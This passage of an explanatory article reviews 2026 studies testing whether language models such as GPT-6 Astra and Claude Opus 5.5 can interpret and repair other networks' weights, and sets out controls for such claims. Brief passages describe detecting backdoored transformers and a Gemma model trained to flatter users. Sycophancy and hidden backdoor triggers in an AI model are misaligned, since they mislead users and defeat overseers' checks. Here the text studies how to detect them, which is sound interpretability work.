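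The researchers then split the task up so that, for each input, the reader ran five times, once for each multiplication by a weight matrix, while ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and passed the results along. This way, accuracy on transformers absent from training was 99.0%. The reader had learned to multiply by whatever matrix it was given, but not to chain several such steps together.

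Simulating a network is not the same as interpreting it, since anyone with the weights can run the network. Kabra and colleagues also trained a reader to answer questions about harmless oddities in weights, such as dead neurons. Although this reader saw no backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) in training, it helped identify transformers that had them, with an AUROC of 0.93 for a standard type of backdoor and 0.81 across four types.

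### Weights pasted into a prompt

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could read another network's weights with no special training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it what those networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming. The table covers the reading tests.

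| Networks | Weights in each | Question | Right answers | Could Astra use Python? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 game players | 17,253 | Which game? | 4 of 4 | no |
| 3 image generators | 23,824 | Which shape? | 3 of 3 | no |
| 3 small language models | 7.2 million | Which language? | 6 of 6 | yes |
| The same 3 models | 7.2 million | Which heads copy? | all heads in 3 of 3 | yes |
| Pairs of Gemma 3 models | 270 million | Which one flatters the user? | 0 of 4 | yes |

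The last column matters because the post's summary uses the phrase "just looking at the raw weights". *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra had only the printed numbers in the game and shape tests and in one repair, all on networks with fewer than 172,000 weights. In the tests on language models, it could write code to analyse the weights.

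The game-playing networks choose moves on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square has five inputs, which the prompt labels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights attach directly to a labelled square. If the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, the agent is probably a paddle and the game is probably Breakout.

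Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, got much the same information with three lines of Python. The code treats the 32 weights from each input as a vector and plots the vectors' lengths as a map of the grid. Goedecke thinks most people would recognise at least three of the four games from these maps. The task doesn't require the largest models either. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to a 17-gigabyte model, which named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after about an hour each.

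Astra had to make its map without running any code. Eam and Skye (2026) tested this ability separately in *What Did Astra See?* They gave Astra the colour values of a small picture as a list of numbers, without the picture's width or height, and it guessed the picture was the jack of spades. Astra also drew the maze from the weights of the Pac-Man network. Arranging a list of numbers into a picture seems to be a large part of what the game test measures.

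The image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Each had learned to draw circles, squares or triangles. Astra named all three shapes but drew them as outlines, whereas the networks draw them filled. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that the last layer of such a network connects its hidden units to pixels, so those weights already look something like pictures.

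The small language models were a stricter test. Takehi and colleagues removed the parts that turn characters into vectors and vectors back into characters, leaving only the four middle blocks. Astra correctly identified the training text each time as Python code, English, or Japanese written in Latin letters, but with only 48% to 62% confidence. It also listed exactly the heads that copy. If "AB" appeared earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again, a copying head finds the earlier pair and makes "B" more likely. This is the strongest result of the reading tests because the researchers could check the list against the heads' measured behaviour.

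In each pair of Gemma models, one had learned to answer questions correctly and the other to agree with whatever the user suggested, which researchers call sycophancy. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model from weights alone. Once it could see where each model's heads attended on texts it chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, but Maier notes that random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

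Takehi and colleagues released the full logs of their experiments, so others could check what Astra had done. But they ran each test only a few times and reported no controls for answers that Astra could have guessed.

### The same tests with controls

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the original model, and mostly with newly trained networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and made several attempts on most networks. Ten of the networks had never been trained, and every prompt about what a network had learned allowed "untrained" as an answer. Opus recognised all ten, often from the range of their weights. By default, the software library PyTorch draws the starting weights of a unit with n inputs from between −1/√n and 1/√n, so with 128 inputs none exceeds about 0.088 in magnitude.

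The game-playing networks in this study had learned Atari games. Each took the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input, with no grid or labels, and chose from the same 18 actions. Opus named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man.

Opus's answers drew on both the weights and what it remembered about the games. It could tell from the weights which bytes each network relied on most, and Kundu's own calculations agreed almost exactly. For Breakout these included bytes 99 and 101, and Opus remembered from published maps of the console's memory that these hold the ball's position. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but could not match them to any map it remembered, and its guesses included Breakout. Opus needed less recall for Freeway because the network's output weights strongly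 favoured moving up, which is most of what a player does in that game.

Kundu tried to remove clues from the network's shape in a test with four standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The problems have different numbers of inputs and actions, so Kundu padded them all to eight inputs and four actions. But one of the four, a moon-landing game called LunarLander, already has that shape. Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

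Because of the padding, each real action appeared twice in the pole-balancing network, so its output weights came in nearly identical pairs. Opus noticed the pairs every time but mistook them for the lander's two side engines. It did better in some attempts on MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. One input had weights of up to 17, while the others had weights below 0.8. Opus reasoned that such large weights must compensate for a very small input, and that the car's speed never exceeds 0.07.

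For a second version, Kundu chose ten inputs and five actions, a shape that matched none of the standard control problems but did match a less famous multi-agent game. Opus relied on the shape and wrongly named that game in 21 of 28 attempts. It answered correctly in the other seven, which were the only attempts where it considered that some inputs might be unused. An unused input is always zero, so training never changes its weights from their random starting values. In one attempt, Opus used this to work out that only six inputs were used and correctly named Acrobot, a problem about swinging up a jointed arm.

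Something similar happened with the image generators. Opus correctly identified squares in four out of five attempts, and triangles equally often, but it described every circle network as drawing handwritten digits, which are a very common training set for small image models. In one of these attempts, it also wrote that the strongest units seemed to trace a ring.

### Copying heads found, languages missed

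Kundu's small language models were much like those in the MIT study. They used the same three kinds of text and again lacked their first and last layers. Opus could analyze the weights with Python but could not run any part of the network. In all 15 runs, it found the head that measurements had identified as copying. Every head it named scored higher on copying than every head it left out, although for two of the models it included some heads that copied only weakly.

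Opus worked this out by multiplying weight matrices together, a method published in 2021 that the prompt had not suggested. For any attention head, one product determines where the head attends and another determines what it adds to the vector. A copying head usually depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the character that came before it. The copying head can then attend to positions marked with the current character and copy the characters there, which are the ones that followed the current character earlier in the text. Opus looked for pairs of heads whose weights fit together in this way, and compared the strength of each fit with that of random matrices.

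A copying head carries out a learned rule, because it works for any repeated pattern. A language model that finds this head from the weights alone, in a network with 7 million of them, is interpreting the network's structure.

When Kundu asked what text the models had learned from, Opus answered "English" in all 15 runs. This was correct for the English model, but Opus would have given the same answer without examining it. Opus estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the other two only 26 to 38. This was a useful clue, because code uses many more symbols. Opus gave a reason to discount the difference and kept its answer, though with only 30% to 40% confidence.

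In the sycophancy test, by contrast, Opus identified the sycophantic Gemma model from the weights in all six runs, where Astra had failed. Kundu had also supplied the table of vectors for the models' tokens, so Opus could calculate which tokens each head copies. It chose the model whose late heads more strongly copied answer labels such as "A" and "B", since a sycophantic model has to repeat the label the user suggests. There were only three pairs of models, and both runs on each pair named the same head, so the result is closer to three successes than to six. The heads that Opus named also failed Kundu's test of where they attend, and Kundu did not ablate them to see whether they cause the behaviour.

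### Class names from memory

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) separated structure from names more directly. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and pasted the weights into prompts for Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools and was not given the class names. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the dataset's standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Seven hidden units have output weights that separate the two groups, and Opus found this split and named the dataset.

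Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was otherwise the same and just as accurate. Opus found the split at its new position, so it must have read it from the weights. But it went on to name the outputs as if they were still in the usual order:

| Output | What the network detects | Name in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | airplane | bird |
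| 4 | automobile | deer |
| 5 | ship | dog |
| 7 | truck | horse |

Opus interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. It flagged "cat" and "dog" as less alike than expected but did not consider that the order of the classes might have changed. This was a single run, but the result would be hard to explain if Opus had inferred the class names from the weights.

Opus made a similar mistake with a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, which is trees. But it had misidentified the network as an animal classifier, so it labelled the output "frog".

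Opus's smaller calculations were often very good. For networks that Ahmed had stopped after three training updates, Opus inferred that there had been about three from the running average that some layers keep of how much their activations vary. By default, this average starts at 1 and each update keeps 90% of the old value, so after three updates 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains. The stored averages were close to 0.729.

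Another calculation was clever but less reliable. Ahmed trained a network on grey images of Japanese characters, copied into red, green and blue channels. Opus reasoned that identical channels receive identical updates, so the gaps between their weights can never grow. A filter in the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 inputs, so its starting weights lie within 1/√27, or 0.192, of zero, and two of them can initially differ by at most 0.385. The largest gap in the trained network was 0.367, below that limit, and Opus correctly concluded that the images were grey. But the gaps also stayed below the limit, at 0.383, in networks that Ahmed had trained on colour photographs of fast food, so the same argument would have wrongly classified those images as grey. Opus also misidentified the Japanese characters as MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits.

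Ahmed also scrambled the numbers within each layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Opus did not detect the scrambling, though it reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing. It still guessed CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

### How much of this is reading?

The models may be reading structure, recalling familiar templates, or doing ordinary calculations that a person could also do. Recall can't explain how Opus found vehicles at new positions or the copying head in each of three freshly trained models. But it does explain most of the names Opus gave for a network's training data, which usually followed the network's shape or the fame of a dataset, even where Opus's own analysis pointed to a different answer.

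A model that uses ordinary calculation can still be reading the weights. Goedecke argues that a competent researcher could have done everything in the MIT study, and Maier makes a similar point about the copying heads, since Astra found them by a published method. Both are objections to the suggestion that the ability is superhuman. Nanda and colleagues also used a textbook method when they applied a Fourier transform to the weights of the addition network, and their result is still accepted as reading a rule. A language model mostly makes the work faster and cheaper. Kundu's 15 runs on the small language models cost about $21, or $1.40 each, and Opus chose the method itself.

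Most of the successes without tools come from the first or last layer of a network, where the weights connect directly to something with a known meaning, such as a grid square or a pixel. In Ahmed's sessions, the model reported reading these layers closely and only sampling the ones between. Ahmed checked claims about the middle layers against all the hidden units and found that some were wrong. Kabra and colleagues found the same difficulty with a trained reader, which could do each multiplication but not follow a signal through several. This may be a limit on mental arithmetic rather than on understanding, since nobody could follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Opus's work on the copying heads supports that view, because it could use Python there and found a mechanism that spans two layers.

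These weaknesses might also be specific to one model. Kundu and Ahmed both tested only Claude Opus 5.5, and Astra named the languages correctly where Opus failed. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) describes further experiments by Lex Toumbourou, who found that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5. But a stronger model probably also knows more datasets, games and memory maps, so a correct name would be even weaker evidence that it had read the weights.

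### Edits as a test of reading

Repairing a network could be a better test of understanding than naming what it does, since an edit based on a wrong reading of the weights should fail. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a network that drives a car into a ramp, where the car gets stuck. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights without using any tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Kundu's version used a MountainCar network that always pushes right, which cannot work because the engine is weaker than gravity on the slope. Opus diagnosed this correctly from the weights and a recording of one failed run, and its best edit raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The edit used a few units to add a well-known rule, to push in whichever direction the car is already moving, and made that rule override everything else rather than correcting what the network had learned. Nine of Opus's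 ten repairs to this network and a LunarLander network disconnected the trained units altogether. Success therefore depended more on knowing how to solve the task than on understanding the network.

The most widely discussed edit was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. About 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. In Kundu's runs, every answer it finished was correct. Both Astra and Opus could analyse the weights in Python and test their edits on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

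| | Astra | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 before the edit | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| MATH-500 after the edit | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| Weights changed | 131,072 | 6,144 |
| Where | two MLP layers | the final layers |
| What the edit does | subtracts a direction linked to repetition | makes choices more random, "Wait" less likely and the end of reasoning more likely |

Opus made the model's choices more random by multiplying all its output scores by 0.68. A language model's scores are normally divided by a number called the temperature before they become probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. The temperature here was 0.6, so multiplying the scores by 0.68 has the same effect as raising it to 0.6/0.68, or about 0.88. It also strengthens a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. Kundu tested this part of the edit separately and got 20.9%. So 14.2 of the 51.4 points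 gained came from a change that a user could make through the sampling settings instead of the weights.

Astra's edit has no such component, but it isn't clear evidence that Astra read the weights either. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique for pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction. Astra found the direction by comparing short texts with and without repetition, after a prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that a standard optimisation method can choose the changes in a couple of minutes while altering only an eighth as many weights.

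Both models learned about the loops by running Qwen, and two quite different edits stopped the looping. A higher score shows that an edit removed the loops, but not that the editor correctly described how the weights produce them. Neither model could improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, so neither seems to have added any mathematical ability.

### What a claim to have read weights now needs

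A correct answer counts for little unless a reader that ignored the weights would probably have got it wrong. The experiments so far suggest these controls:

- Include untrained and scrambled networks. Opus recognised every untrained one but missed the scrambled one, whose individual numbers still looked trained.
- Change the order of the inputs or outputs. Kundu also reordered the hidden units, which leaves the function the same, but Opus reads each row as a set of numbers and those sets did not change.
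- Use several tasks with one shape, and include accurate networks trained on obscure data.
- Fix the grading rules first, repeat each test, and count how often the reader gives the same answer for other networks. Kundu accepted a game as read only if its name came up in at most 5 of 15 attempts on the other three.
- Compare the reader with something simple, such as Goedecke's map or the classifier that reached 45.1% without the weights.
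- Record whether the reader used code, ran the network or received labels.
- Ablate any part that the reader says is responsible for a behaviour.

Ahmed also proposes giving the language model a network and a specific input, and asking for the exact outputs. The two small XOR networks introduced earlier show why this would be hard to do just by recognising a familiar network. They have the same shape, so a language model that recognised it could correctly answer "XOR" for both. But it would have to follow the weights through both layers to determine which network outputs 1 when both inputs are 0.5.
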